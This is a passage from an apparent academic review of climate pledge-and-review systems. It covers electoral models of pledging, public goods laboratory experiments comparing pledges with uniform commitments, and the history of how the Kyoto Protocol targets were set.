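Let λ be 1 for Green, 1.5 for the voter and 2 for Brown, and let σ be 0.5. Without a pledge, Green cuts 1 unit and Brown cuts 0.5. Green honours pledges of up to 2, and Brown honours pledges of up to about 1.2. If a Green government cares only about policy, it pledges 1. If Brown then wins, it also cuts 1 to avoid the shame of breaking the pledge, twice what it would cut without one. In this case the pledge binds Green's successor and does not weaken.

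A Brown government that cares above all about winning the election pledges cuts of 2. The voter knows that Green would carry out the pledge, which would give the voter a payoff of 2 − 3 = −1 from the country's own cuts. Brown, if elected, would break the pledge and cut only 0.5, which would give the voter about 0.31. Without the pledge, the voter would get 0.25 under Green and 0.31 under Brown, so the pledge turns a slight preference for Brown into a large one.

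Brown's pledge loses force after the election. The record would show an ambitious target, which Brown set with no plans to meet it, followed by a shortfall under Brown. Stronger shaming doesn't solve the problem, because it makes Green willing to honour an even higher pledge, which lets Brown set a more damaging one.

Melnick and Smith illustrate the model with the British case, which fits it only loosely. The Conservatives set a high target and then retreated from some of the policies behind it before an election against a party that voters saw as greener. But Johnson may well have been sincere about the target when he set it, and Labour won in 2024 anyway.

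*Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick 2025) models voters who don't know whether their leader is honest or captured. An honest leader sees the costs of action as the median voter does, while a captured leader also serves special interests and finds action more costly. The leader sends an ambitious or a modest plan to an international organisation, which publishes an imprecise report of it. The leader then decides how much to do. Voters see the report and some evidence of the results, and either re-elect the leader or choose a challenger of unknown type. The winner governs for a second period and, facing no further election, does only what he or she prefers.

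In this model, voters learn nothing from pledges because, in equilibrium, honest and captured leaders make ambitious ones with the same probability. If honest leaders made them more often, voters would reward such pledges, and captured leaders would copy them because pledging requires nothing of them. If captured leaders made them more often, voters would become suspicious of ambitious pledges, and captured leaders would stop making them. Leaders still do more before the election than they would like, because voters take good results as a sign of honesty, but they would do just as much without pledges. More precise reporting by the organisation does not change any of this.

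The pledges in this model never had any force, so they do not erode in the sense used so far. If the model is right, countries with ambitious pledges should do no more than otherwise similar countries with modest ones. Melnick's result also weakens the argument from participation. Leaders in the model are indifferent between joining and staying out, so wide membership is not evidence of willingness to act.

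The result depends on leaders facing no penalty for missing their pledges. In Melnick and Smith's model, a party does face one. If captured leaders faced a similar penalty, they would have less reason to copy an ambitious pledge, and voters might again learn something from pledges. Melnick suggests helping voters see what governments actually do, but only up to a point. In his model, effort is greatest when voters see results with moderate precision, because a little more effort hardly changes a leader's chances when the evidence is very clear or very poor.

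### Review without a standard

A party gains by promising little if reviewers check only whether it keeps its word. The pledge then loses force at the review, which was supposed to make the next pledge more ambitious. Under the Paris Agreement, each party explains for itself how its nationally determined contribution (NDC) is fair and ambitious (C2ES 2024). Expert reviewers compare a party's reports with the reporting guidelines and consider its progress on its own NDC, according to the World Resources Institute's guide *Technical Details*. Under the UN climate convention, the terms for expert analysis of developing countries' reports ruled out discussion of whether those countries' domestic policies were appropriate (UNFCCC 2013).

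In the example with a joint cut of 40, reviewers could give A, B and C each a good report even though the total was 22 units short. The signs of this mechanism are favourable reviews despite a collective shortfall, and later pledges that hardly rise.

The Paris Agreement contains the beginnings of a standard, in that each NDC is expected to go beyond the previous one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The legal scholar Mayer argues that this phrase can sometimes help assess whether a state has met its duty of due diligence. Rajamani, also a legal scholar, thinks the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion robustly reframed the parties' duties to cut emissions, but she finds that national determination dominates and may dilute the opinion's practical effect.

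Researchers outside the formal process can also apply their own standards. Melnick and Smith cite Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen, who compared NDCs with five approaches to fair shares and found that no top emitter's pledge satisfied any of them, so those pledges fell short whichever of the five was right. The choice of principle would matter for C, whose pledge of 2 is too low under equal percentages or ability to pay but more than enough under equal emissions per head.

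### Which mechanisms an agreed rule would share

An agreed rule gives reviewers a standard that they lack under pledging, and it makes commitments harder to revise. A party that lowers its own figure breaks the rule unless the other parties agree to amend it, although that party can still withdraw or argue for a new interpretation.

Delay affects both pledge-based and principle-based commitments. Governments are equally tempted to postpone a target set for ten years from now whether they pledged it or derived it from a principle of equal percentage cuts. A carbon price that polluters pay every year shortens the delay, and governments can either pledge or negotiate such a price.

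Dependence on rivals could be worse under a rule, because a common commitment works only if each party acts because the others do. If all four developers accepted the same test on condition that everyone kept to it, W's defection would release the other three at once. They could, however, agree in advance to tolerate one defection, whereas in the example X chose its stricter condition alone.

Parties can also exploit the wording of a rule. A country could charge the agreed carbon price and return the money to the same polluters as a subsidy. Other parties have more reason to object to this than to a weakened pledge, since they are bearing the full cost of the same rule.

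As for elections, a Green government could use a treaty to bind its successor, probably more firmly than a pledge would. Brown's tactic would be harder to carry out, because other countries would have to accept the same excessive rule. Melnick's result doesn't apply directly, because it concerns figures that leaders choose for themselves. Voters might still try to infer a leader's type from the decision to join the treaty.

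### When revising a pledge is right

A country may learn that its emissions data were wrong, or that a technology it was counting on does not work. Holding it to its original target might then do little good. Baker and Roser go further and ask whether climate pledges are promises at all. In 2013 negotiators replaced the word "commitment" with "contribution" to avoid suggesting legal force. Baker and Roser conclude that countries treat nationally determined contributions (NDCs) as less binding than promises but more serious than forecasts, since shaming a country for missing a forecast would make no sense.

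A government's duty to keep an international pledge may be weaker than it looks, for several reasons. The pledge binds citizens who never agreed to it, so the government must also respond to what those citizens want now. Part of the reason to keep a pledge is fairness to others who keep theirs, and that reason is weaker when many don't. Some developing countries may also have pledged under pressure.

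Baker and Roser also judge the gap by its cause. They do not blame a country if the gap arises because it lacked information or because policies take time to catch up with targets. If a government meant its pledge and then gave way to political change, they still hold it accountable, because it chose how to respond. A government may also never have expected to deliver, but even then it can have a respectable motive, such as building support for action by setting a goal slightly out of reach.

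It is unclear whether strictly insisting that countries keep their pledges would cut emissions. It could build trust between countries, but it could also lead governments to pledge less, as some negotiators feared at Paris. Baker and Roser cannot say which effect is larger, and they recommend judging each case individually.

They also hold, however, that justice already requires rich countries to cut emissions, regardless of their pledges, and that most NDCs fall short of what justice requires. A rich country whose NDC falls short therefore can't justify lowering it by saying that the original pledge was not quite a promise.

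A further practical difficulty is that the party that benefits from a lower pledge decides whether the facts have changed. It could make its decision easier to check by stating in advance what evidence would lead it to revise the pledge, and by keeping the old text public. An agreed rule can deal with some changes without leaving the decision to that party. If A's income falls from 400 to 200, the ability-to-pay rule lowers its cut from 16 to 10 and raises B's from 20 to 25 and C's from 4 to 5, so the total remains 40. Under a pledge system, if A halves a pledge of 10, nobody has to make up the missing 5. B and C might well resent having to make larger cuts under the rule because of A's recession, though, and a pledge system avoids that dispute by leaving the gap unfilled.

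## Laboratory experiments with pledges and common commitments

Each climate agreement happened only once, so nobody can observe what the same states would have done under a different procedure. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign groups to different procedures and compare the results. Most of these experiments use a form of public goods game. Each player receives money and decides how much to put into a common project, which benefits every player whether or not they contributed. A player earns most by keeping everything, but the group earns most if everyone contributes.

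Purely selfish players would contribute nothing. Many real players are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to and cut back if others give less than they do. When people play the game repeatedly, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall, as conditional cooperators react to players who give little.

### Pledges with peer review

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of five. Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each, 15 red chips worth €1 each, and a fund, €19 for most groups, which they could lose but not contribute. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a "catastrophe" cost each member €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the risk of catastrophe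 by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100 chips.

The group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up expensive red ones. Above 50 chips, another red chip was worth €0.45 to each player, €0.05 directly and €0.40 through the lower risk. The group gained €2.25 from it, but the player who contributed it paid €1 and so lost €0.55. Each player ended with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

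After three practice rounds, each group played once for money. Every player proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Players contributed in two stages and saw one another's choices after every step. Before contributing, they guessed what the others would give and earned €1 for a good guess.

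Ten groups played without a review. In the other groups, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do, and everyone saw the average grades. Ten groups did this after the pledges, nine between the two contribution stages, and ten after the second stage. The grades did not affect payments.

In all four versions the average target exceeded the average pledge, which exceeded the average contribution. Groups with a review before or after the contributions set significantly higher targets than groups without one, and groups with any of the three kinds of review pledged somewhat more. Review had a smaller effect on contributions. A review after the pledges or midway made no detectable difference. Groups with a review at the end contributed 19 per cent more than groups without one (about 69 chips compared with 58), and their average risk of catastrophe was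 62 per cent instead of 84 per cent. The difference was not quite significant (P = .112). If review had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. With ten groups in each version, and contributions ranging from 25 to 95 chips among groups with a final review, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The timing of the review also changed what players rewarded. When they graded one another straight after the pledges, they gave better grades for higher pledges. When they graded midway, they ignored the pledges and based their grades on the first contributions. When they graded at the end, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had contributed the same but pledged less. An early review may therefore encourage large pledges without making players more likely to keep them.

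Barrett and Dannenberg divided the 39 groups by how much they contributed. They counted players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as free riders.

| Group averages | 75 chips or more | Between 50 and 75 | 50 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 11 | 22 | 6 |
| Group target | 93.6 | 91.4 | 85.3 |
| Sum of pledges | 91.4 | 84.6 | 74.5 |
| Contribution players expected from each other member | 16.8 | 14.6 | 11.9 |
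| First-stage contribution per player | 12.6 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Free riders per group | 0.09 | 0.41 | 1.66 |

Every group that contributed a lot had pledged a lot, but high pledges did not guarantee high contributions. With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, while players who pledged a lot sometimes gave very little. Conditional cooperators would give up red chips only if the others seemed likely to do the same, and low pledges made that seem unlikely. High pledges made it seem likely, but they cost nothing, so a free rider could announce 20 chips as easily as anyone else. Once the first contributions exposed the free riders, the conditional cooperators gave less in the second stage. The six least successful groups had pledged 74.5 chips on average, enough for about an even chance of avoiding catastrophe, but contributed too few to have any chance.

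Barrett and Dannenberg describe a causal chain in which review raises targets, higher targets raise pledges, higher pledges raise expectations, and higher expectations raise contributions. But they varied only the review. A cooperative person may propose a high target, pledge a lot, expect a lot from others and contribute a lot without any of these causing the next, so getting an uncooperative player to pledge more might not make that player contribute more.

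The experiment also did not test whether pledging itself helps, because the groups without review made pledges too. *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation* (McEvoy, Haller and Blanco, 2022) points out that the design cannot separate the effect of pledges from that of setting a group target.

### Individual, complex and uniform commitments

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment that directly compares pledge-based and common commitments. The 500 participants in Munich played five rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. Their payment depended on one randomly chosen round and averaged €19.91.

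In the main version, player A started with 200 units of experimental money, B with 120, C with 100 and D with 80. Each unit any player invested in the common project returned 0.4 units to A, 0.4 to B, 0.8 to C and 0.6 to D. The group earned the most when it invested 300 units in total, an average of 75 per player.

Players first chose whether to take part in a negotiation. Those who did could exchange public proposals for three minutes before committing themselves. All four players then invested, including any who had stayed out. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three kinds of commitment:

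- With individual commitments, each participant chose a minimum for his or her own investment.
- With a complex common commitment, participants had to agree unanimously on a list that set a separate amount for each of them.
- With a uniform common commitment, each participant proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all participants.

In some sessions, players had to invest at least what they had committed, while in others they could break their commitments without penalty. A further set used enforceable commitments and four identical players. The table gives commitments and investments as percentages of the level that was best for the group, averaged over all players, including those who stayed out.

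| Per cent | Individual | Complex common | Uniform common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal players, enforced** | | | |
| Took part | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Committed | 40 | 33 | 73 |
| Invested | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| **Unequal players, not enforced** | | | |
| Took part | 83 | 89 | 87 |
| Committed | 65 | 25 | 78 |
| Invested | 34 | 34 | 52 |
| **Identical players, enforced** | | | |
| Took part | 83 | 74 | 63 |
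| Committed | 37 | 42 | 49 |
| Invested | 41 | 58 | 57 |

With unequal players and enforcement, the uniform commitment nearly doubled investment. It led to significantly more investment than either of the other two (P < .001). Both differences remained in an analysis that allowed for players in the same pool influencing one another. In that analysis, players invested an estimated 28.7 units more under a uniform commitment than under individual ones (standard error 4).

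Only 43 per cent of the negotiations over a complex list ended in agreement, although those agreements reached 87 per cent of the best level. Individual commitments required no agreement, but participants committed themselves to only 48 per cent of the best level. Under the uniform procedure, participants committed themselves to 89 per cent of the best level on average. The participant with the lowest proposal could make everyone else invest more by raising that proposal, which is the countervailing force that Weitzman described.

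Part of this advantage comes from the rules for reaching agreement. Under the uniform procedure the lowest proposal took effect automatically, so talks could not break down. The complex commitment required everybody to accept the same list. A uniform commitment that also needed unanimous acceptance might have done less well.

#### How differences between players mattered

Among identical players, investment was 58 per cent under the complex commitment and 57 per cent under the uniform one, both significantly higher than the 41 per cent under individual commitments. Schmidt and Ockenfels explain that identical players have an obvious solution, equal investments, whereas unequal players negotiating a complex commitment do not. They conclude that this lack of an obvious solution is the main reason the uniform commitment did better among unequal players.

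Their figures only partly support this. When the players were identical, investment rose by 10 points under the complex commitment but fell by 26 under the uniform one, so the gap closed mainly because the uniform commitment did worse. Participation under the uniform commitment was also much lower, at 63 per cent, which accounts for at least part of the fall in investment. About half the complex negotiations still failed, even though an obvious solution was available.

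When players were identical, participation was 20 percentage points higher under individual commitments than under a uniform one, but investment was still higher under the uniform commitment. This matters for the case for pledges because it resembles Harstad's trade-off between participation and depth. When players were unequal, there was no such trade-off, since participation was almost the same under both.

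The unequal players had a good selfish reason to stay out. A would earn 245 if all four invested 75, but 296 if A stayed out and the other three bound themselves to invest 80 each. B, C and D also stood to gain by staying out, yet more than four-fifths of the players joined. This result is encouraging for common commitments, though a government with as much to gain by staying out might not join so readily.

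Players' wealth and returns affected how much they invested but not whether they took part. Across the three enforced procedures with unequal players, B and D invested about 15 units less than A. C, who had half A's money but gained twice as much from each unit, invested about as much as A.

A uniform minimum of 75 would take almost all of D's 80 units and less than two-fifths of A's 200. All four would still gain compared with nobody investing, A and B by 45 each, C by 165 and D by 105. Schmidt and Ockenfels did not include a player like the earlier example's party L, which did worse under any uniform level than under separate pledges, so their results do not show whether such a party would join without compensation.

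#### What enforcement changed

When individual commitments were not enforced, players promised 65 per cent of the best level of investment and invested 34 per cent. When commitments were enforceable, they promised 40 per cent, a drop Bodansky warned might also occur with states, but invested 45 per cent. Enforcement therefore raised investment by 11 percentage points, compared with 31 under the uniform commitment, whereas MacKay and colleagues argued that it achieves nothing where parties choose their own commitments.

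Players also invested more under an unenforced uniform commitment than under enforced individual ones. But they fell short of the uniform commitment, investing 52 per cent after committing to 78.

### Pledges that a partner can reject

Schmidt and Ockenfels did not let players reject another's individual commitment, as Harstad's model does. The model predicts that pledges will exceed business as usual only if the parties are uncertain about one another's patience. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) tested a simplified version of the model with 310 participants at the University of Auckland. Participants played 20 rounds in pairs and changed partners each round. One round counted for payment, and participants earned NZ$23 on average.

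Each player started with 12 units, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to each player. In the baseline, players chose their contributions without pledging or voting. In the other three versions, they made pledges, saw both pledges, and voted on whether to carry them out. If either player voted no, neither contributed and each received a fallback payment. This payment replaced the new round of pledges that follows a rejection in Harstad's model.

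In the first version with voting, the fallback was always 12, the amount each player would have kept if neither contributed. In the second, each player's fallback was equally likely to be 6 or 18, and both players learned the two amounts before pledging. In the third, they learned the amounts after pledging but before voting. A player with a high fallback represents a patient government, which loses less by rejecting a weak set of pledges.

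| Version | Predicted average pledge | Actual average pledge | Pairs that accepted | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | – | – | – | 2.6 |
| Fallback always 12 | 0 to 2 | 7.6 | 70% | 5.5 |
| Fallback known before pledging | 2 to 5.5 | 5.7 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Fallback learned after pledging | 12 | 6.2 | 46% | 3.3 |

Theory predicted almost no benefit from voting in the version where the fallback was certain to be 12, but players contributed twice as much as in the baseline (P = .021) and kept this up for all 20 rounds. Players who pledged before learning the fallbacks should in theory have pledged everything, because a partner who turned out to have 18 would reject anything less, but they pledged about half. Average earnings were about 10 per cent higher than in the baseline in all three versions with voting, and did not differ significantly between them. Earnings in the versions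 with uncertain fallbacks were higher than the low contributions suggest, because pairs usually rejected pledges when at least one player had a high fallback to collect.

Lippert and Tremewan attribute the success of voting to conditional cooperation. In an ordinary public goods game, a conditional cooperator who contributes a lot may meet a partner who contributes nothing. With a vote, the cooperator can pledge a lot, see what the partner pledges, and reject the pair of pledges if the partner's is too small. Trying to cooperate therefore carries little risk, and a cooperator who is disappointed by one partner has no reason to pledge less with a new partner in the next round.

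Rejection also hurts a low pledger more than a high one. If one player pledges 12 and the other 6, accepting gives them 13.5 and 19.5 units. If the first player votes no, that player loses 1.5 units and the second loses 7.5. About 6 per cent of all votes hurt both the voter and the partner in this way. The threat of rejection can influence pledges even if players seldom carry it out.

Uncertainty about the fallback worked less well than predicted, partly because some players were too generous. After learning that their own fallback was 18, they accepted pledges that paid them less, which helped a partner whose fallback was only 6. Such votes made up 6.9 per cent of all votes when players learned the fallbacks late, 3.5 per cent when they knew them beforehand, and almost none when the fallback was fixed. These votes weakened the penalty for a low pledge. Pledging everything was still the most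 profitable choice under uncertainty, but it paid only 10 per cent more than pledging nothing. With a fixed fallback, the best pledge paid 25 per cent more than the worst.

The version with known fallbacks also provides evidence of leverage, since players with a better outside option got better terms under pledging. Players with a fallback of 6 pledged 8.1 units on average when their partner's fallback was 18. Pledging all 12 would have raised these weaker players' expected earnings by 81 per cent compared with pledging nothing. The stronger partners earned most by pledging little, and their contributions declined over the rounds, which Lippert and Tremewan attribute to learning to exploit their position. The experiment did not test whether a better outside option would bring equally good terms in negotiations over a rule.

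### Small steps, ratchets and reputations

Repeating pledges may also strengthen a pledge system. Climate negotiators have discussed meeting more often, and under the Paris Agreement each NDC is expected to go beyond the last. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) tested both ideas online with 368 students in 92 groups of four, in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*. Each group stayed together for five rounds. Each player received 100 units per round, and each unit contributed paid 0.5 to every member.

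Some groups contributed once per round, while others contributed in five steps and saw the results after each step. In half the groups of each kind, a ratchet required players to contribute at least as much in each round as in the previous one. Players made no pledges, so the game tests actual contributions.

Smaller steps roughly doubled contributions, from 31.5 to 59.5 without the ratchet and from 28.7 to 58.4 with it (P < .001 for both). Without the ratchet, players risked little by going first at each step. They gave only 17.7 units in the first step of an average round but kept contributing in later steps once they saw others doing so.

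The ratchet made no significant difference to average contributions. Groups that contributed once per round started lower with the ratchet (20.9 units) than without it (46.4), because players knew that they could not reduce their contributions later if others exploited them. Some negotiators at Paris had feared the same effect from a ban on lowering NDCs. By the fifth round, groups with the ratchet were contributing 35.6 units and those without it 11.1. The lower early contributions offset the higher later ones over five rounds, but might not over ten.

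McEvoy and colleagues compared groups that could announce non-binding pledges with groups that could not. Players could spend money on mitigation, which lowered the risk of a loss for the whole group. In some versions they could also spend it on adaptation, which reduced only their own loss. Pledges did not raise average spending on mitigation when it was the only option. When adaptation was also available, pledges initially led players to spend more on mitigation and less on adaptation. This average effect disappeared over time as players pledged less, although groups with higher pledges continued to spend more on mitigation.

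A pledge may also carry more weight if the party making it has a good record. Goeschl and Soldà (2023), in *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, ran an online experiment with 795 participants in groups of three. One player in each group had been able to make a promise to someone else in an earlier, separate game, and had either kept or broken it. The group then shared a pot of 60 tokens. Each player could take up to 20 tokens and first announced how many they would take, but the announcement was not binding. A token was worth 10 cents to the player who took it, or 5 cents to each of the three if it stayed in the pot.

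When the other two knew that the third had kept a promise, they left more tokens in the pot, starting in the first round. They also responded more cooperatively to the same pledge from a known promise-keeper than from a known promise-breaker. Knowing that the third player had broken a promise did not make them measurably less cooperative than knowing nothing. If the same holds for states, a review that reliably identifies which states kept past pledges could be useful even without penalties.

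### Why the results conflict

Lippert and Tremewan are fairly optimistic about pledge and review, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding other measures to it. The two experiments let players respond to a low pledge in very different ways. In Auckland, a partner could reject it and keep their own money. In Magdeburg, the others could only give it a bad grade, and anyone who contributed anyway remained exposed to free riders. Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement are closer to the Magdeburg case, since no country can reject another's NDC. But countries can withhold later action, which gives them some of the protection that players in Auckland had from being able to reject a pledge.

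The vote is also hard to transfer to larger groups. In a pair, a no vote affects only the partner whose pledge was too low, but in a group of five it would also deprive three others of an agreement they might like, and one stubborn member could block everyone. The Magdeburg groups also needed expensive contributions from several members before they could reduce the risk of catastrophe at all, so one or two free riders did more damage.

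Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Contributions in Lippert and Tremewan's most successful version were 46 per cent of the maximum, compared with 22 per cent in the baseline. Individual commitments with enforcement in Schmidt and Ockenfels's main version produced 45 per cent, well below the 83 per cent under a uniform commitment. The games differ too much for the similarity between 46 and 45 per cent to mean much, but the results are compatible, since pledges can improve on having no institution and still do much worse than an agreed rule. None of these experiments compared a uniform commitment with pledges that others could reject.

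The content of the pledge may matter too. Goeschl and Soldà cite an experiment by Koessler and colleagues in which players could pledge to contribute 75 per cent of their money, and a non-binding pledge worked as well as a binding one. The researchers had set the amount and players chose only whether to promise it, which resembles signing up to a common rule more than writing an NDC. When McEvoy and colleagues let players choose the amount, it shrank over time.

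Conditional cooperation explains much of the remaining pattern. A uniform commitment, a vote and small steps all limit how much a cooperative player can lose to a free rider, and players contributed more under each. Grades did not limit this loss, and a ratchet made players more vulnerable to it.

### Limits of the laboratory evidence

The participants were mostly students playing for a few euros or dollars of their own money, whereas governments spend public money and answer to voters. No player faced an election or handed a pledge to a successor, so the experiments cannot test the domestic mechanisms that Melnick and Smith model.

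The experiments also leave out most of the ways commitments erode. Players kept or broke their pledges within minutes. They could not move a deadline, change a base year or reinterpret a vague promise, because pledges came in chips or units that everyone could count. The gap between pledges and contributions therefore measures players simply failing to do what they pledged, in conditions where failure was easy to see.

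The groups had two to five members. Under a uniform commitment the lowest proposal applies to everyone, and among almost 200 countries at least one would probably propose close to zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels accept this and suggest starting with a club of major economies, then using trade measures and financial support to bring in others. Their experiment does not test that strategy, because every player who joined the negotiation had the same power to limit the common commitment.

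A uniform minimum also differs from a principle of fairness. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that a rule based on national income or past emissions may suit some problems better, but they did not let players choose between rules. Participants negotiating a complex commitment had to settle whether D should invest less because it was poor or C more because it gained most, and they often failed to agree. The uniform procedure avoided these questions, but countries would face them in choosing a rule.

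## Negotiation history: how the Kyoto targets were set

The industrialised countries negotiated separate emission targets for over two and a half years, from a conference in Berlin in 1995 to one in Kyoto in December 1997, and agreed only after they gave up looking for a rule to set them. By comparison, unequal players in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment had three minutes to agree on a separate amount for each player, and more than half of their negotiations failed.

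The Berlin conference decided that industrialised countries should accept numerical limits on emissions and that developing countries should take on no new commitments. It did not decide how to divide the effort among the industrialised countries. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000) follows that question through each draft. Depledge wrote it under contract to the secretariat of the UN climate convention, and Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, reviewed it. Her account may favour his view of events, but she takes the countries' positions from their official submissions.

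### The rules on offer

| Rule | Supporters | Which industrialised countries would cut more |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | European Union, United States, developing countries, small island states | None, since all would cut by the same percentage |
| Growth and trade | Australia | Those with slower growth, exports that depend less on fossil fuels, and higher emissions per unit of GDP |
| Emissions and income | Norway, Iceland | Those with higher emissions per head and per unit of GDP, higher incomes and less renewable energy |
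| Emissions per head | Switzerland and, at first, France | Those with higher emissions per head |
| Historical responsibility | Brazil | Those that had contributed more to the build-up of greenhouse gases |

Supporters of a flat rate disagreed about how large the cut should be. The small island states wanted a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide by 2005, the European Union a 15 per cent cut in three gases by 2010, and the United States a return to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The Union also planned to divide its own cut unequally among its members, with Luxembourg reducing its emissions by 30 per cent and Portugal allowed to increase them by 40 per cent. When asked why it opposed unequal targets for everyone else, the Union said that even its 15 members had found it hard to agree on them. Australia responded by giving its own proposal the same range, from −30 to +40 per cent.

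The other proposals tended to suit the countries that made them, and Lange and colleagues later found a similar pattern. Australia exported a lot of coal, and Norway and Iceland already had plenty of hydroelectric power. Iceland, which was planning an aluminium smelter, later dropped emissions per unit of GDP from its list and added the share of emissions from industrial processes.

Brazil's rule based targets on countries' past emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so a country that industrialised early has contributed more to warming than its current emissions suggest. Sari (2005), in *Developing Country Participation*, attributes roughly four-fifths of the build-up between 1950 and 1990 to the industrialised countries. Brazil also wanted countries that missed their targets to pay into a fund for clean projects in the developing world. Negotiators dropped the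 penalty, and the fund became the Clean Development Mechanism, through which industrialised countries buy emission credits from such projects.

Equal entitlements per person would have required the largest change. According to Sari, the industrialised countries had 20 per cent of the world's people in 1990 and produced 60 per cent of its emissions. With world emissions held constant, the rule would have required these countries to cut their emissions by two-thirds. It would also have set limits, though generous ones, for developing countries, which the Berlin mandate had exempted from new commitments. At Kyoto, emissions per head could therefore serve only as an indicator for dividing cuts among the industrialised countries.

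In the summer of 1997, supporters of a flat rate merged their proposals into one text, but supporters of differentiated targets could not. In October, Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho of Brazil, who chaired the working group on targets, asked Switzerland to find common ground among them. The consultations produced a list of every criterion anyone had proposed, to be taken into account "as appropriate". The list was long enough to justify almost any target, and further Swiss consultations at Kyoto did not change it.

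Support for a flat rate also weakened. On the first day at Kyoto, the United States accepted differentiation within narrow limits, and the European Union said it could do so if other major economies made an equivalent effort. Estrada had expected this, and had said months earlier that he could imagine only one kind of differentiation, in which countries negotiated their own targets. On 9 December he removed both the flat rate and the criteria from the draft. Depledge describes what remained as "a form of pledging", which the conference never formally decided to adopt.

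Countries could have agreed on a total emissions target first and divided it later. An early draft included this option, but governments wanted to leave Kyoto knowing their own obligations, and said they could not ratify a treaty that left these uncertain.

### The last three days

On 8 December Estrada gave countries until three o'clock the next afternoon to send him their numbers. No new ones arrived, so he issued his own list that evening, based on earlier offers, what he had heard about each country's latest position, and his wish for the strongest possible result. He put the European Union at −8 per cent, about halfway between its own proposal and the American one. Several delegations, with their ministers, then visited him to discuss whether they could accept their targets.

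Estrada's next draft left the numbers blank. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), the final committee session began at 1 a.m. on 11 December. Near its end, Estrada invited the industrialised countries to submit their final figures. Their representatives walked up to the podium, and the secretariat entered the figures in the table. The committee adopted them without debate, though Luxembourg asked for a footnote about the European Union's arrangement and Iceland said its target was unattainable.

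The table shows changes from 1990, in per cent. The final targets are those in Annex B of the *Kyoto Protocol* (1997).

| | Opening proposal | Estrada's list | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −15 | −8 | −8 |
| United States | 0 | −5 | −7 |
| Japan | −5, differentiated | −4.5 | −6 |
| Canada | −3 | −5 | −6 |
| Russia | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Ukraine | – | −5 | 0 |
| Norway | – | +5 | +1 |
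| Australia | An increase, not quantified | +5 | +8 |
| Iceland | – | +10 | +10 |

All but nine parties kept the number Estrada had given them. The United States, Japan, Canada and Norway accepted stronger targets, while Russia, Ukraine, Australia, Poland and Hungary took weaker ones. When the United States indicated that it might go further, Estrada raised the collective target from 5 to 6 per cent, but he had to lower it after Russia and Ukraine submitted targets of zero. The final numbers added up to a cut of 5.2 per cent, and no party had to make up the difference.

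Setting the Kyoto targets was still more of a negotiation than submitting NDCs under the Paris Agreement. Estrada, the chair, proposed a number for every country and wanted the big economies' numbers to be comparable. The American and Japanese targets rose after each government had seen what he expected of the other, although the record does not prove that either target rose because of the other.

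Countries also won concessions in the counting rules. In the final session, Australia secured a clause that let some countries include emissions from land-use change in their 1990 baseline. For a country that emitted 20 units from clearing land and 100 from other sources in 1990, the clause raises the emissions allowed under a 108 per cent target from 108 units to 129.6. The country could then meet much of its target by clearing less land. Iceland obtained a promise of further work on countries where a single project, such as its planned smelter, would greatly affect national emissions.

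The editorial *Avoiding a COP out* says the differences between the targets have "no defensible basis" and attributes them partly to political horse-trading and unequal power. It also mentions the wish to get commitments from every industrialised country, which is the main argument for negotiating targets instead of deriving them from a formula. Negotiators settled the numbers in three days, after years of discussion had failed to produce a formula.

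### The "top-down" label

Writers on climate policy often call the Kyoto Protocol top-down and contrast it with the bottom-up Paris Agreement. Depledge (2022), in *The “top-down” Kyoto Protocol*, would drop the metaphor. She objects that writers seldom define it and that it has encouraged the false belief that the targets were imposed on governments. She attributes this mistake partly to confusing process with substance and partly to a wish to make Paris look better.

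Her objection is right about how countries arrived at the numbers, but it is less damaging to Bodansky, who calls a commitment top-down when states define its content internationally. At Kyoto, states agreed to cover six gases, convert them into one unit, use a common period from 2008 to 2012, and make the targets binding. Governments largely chose their own target levels, but they could not choose how to measure them. There were limited exceptions, such as the base years of some former communist countries. Kyoto was closer to a set of binding pledges with common accounting than to either stereotype.

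### Surplus allowances

Russia's and Ukraine's targets allowed them to emit as much as in 1990, just before their economies collapsed. Negotiators could already see that emissions had fallen. According to the educational website Choose Climate, Russian carbon dioxide emissions fell from 14.9 tonnes per person in 1990 to 10.4 in 1995. Russia had argued that former communist countries should be able to stay at 1990 levels until their income per head reached the average of the other industrialised countries. The conference never adopted this principle as a rule.

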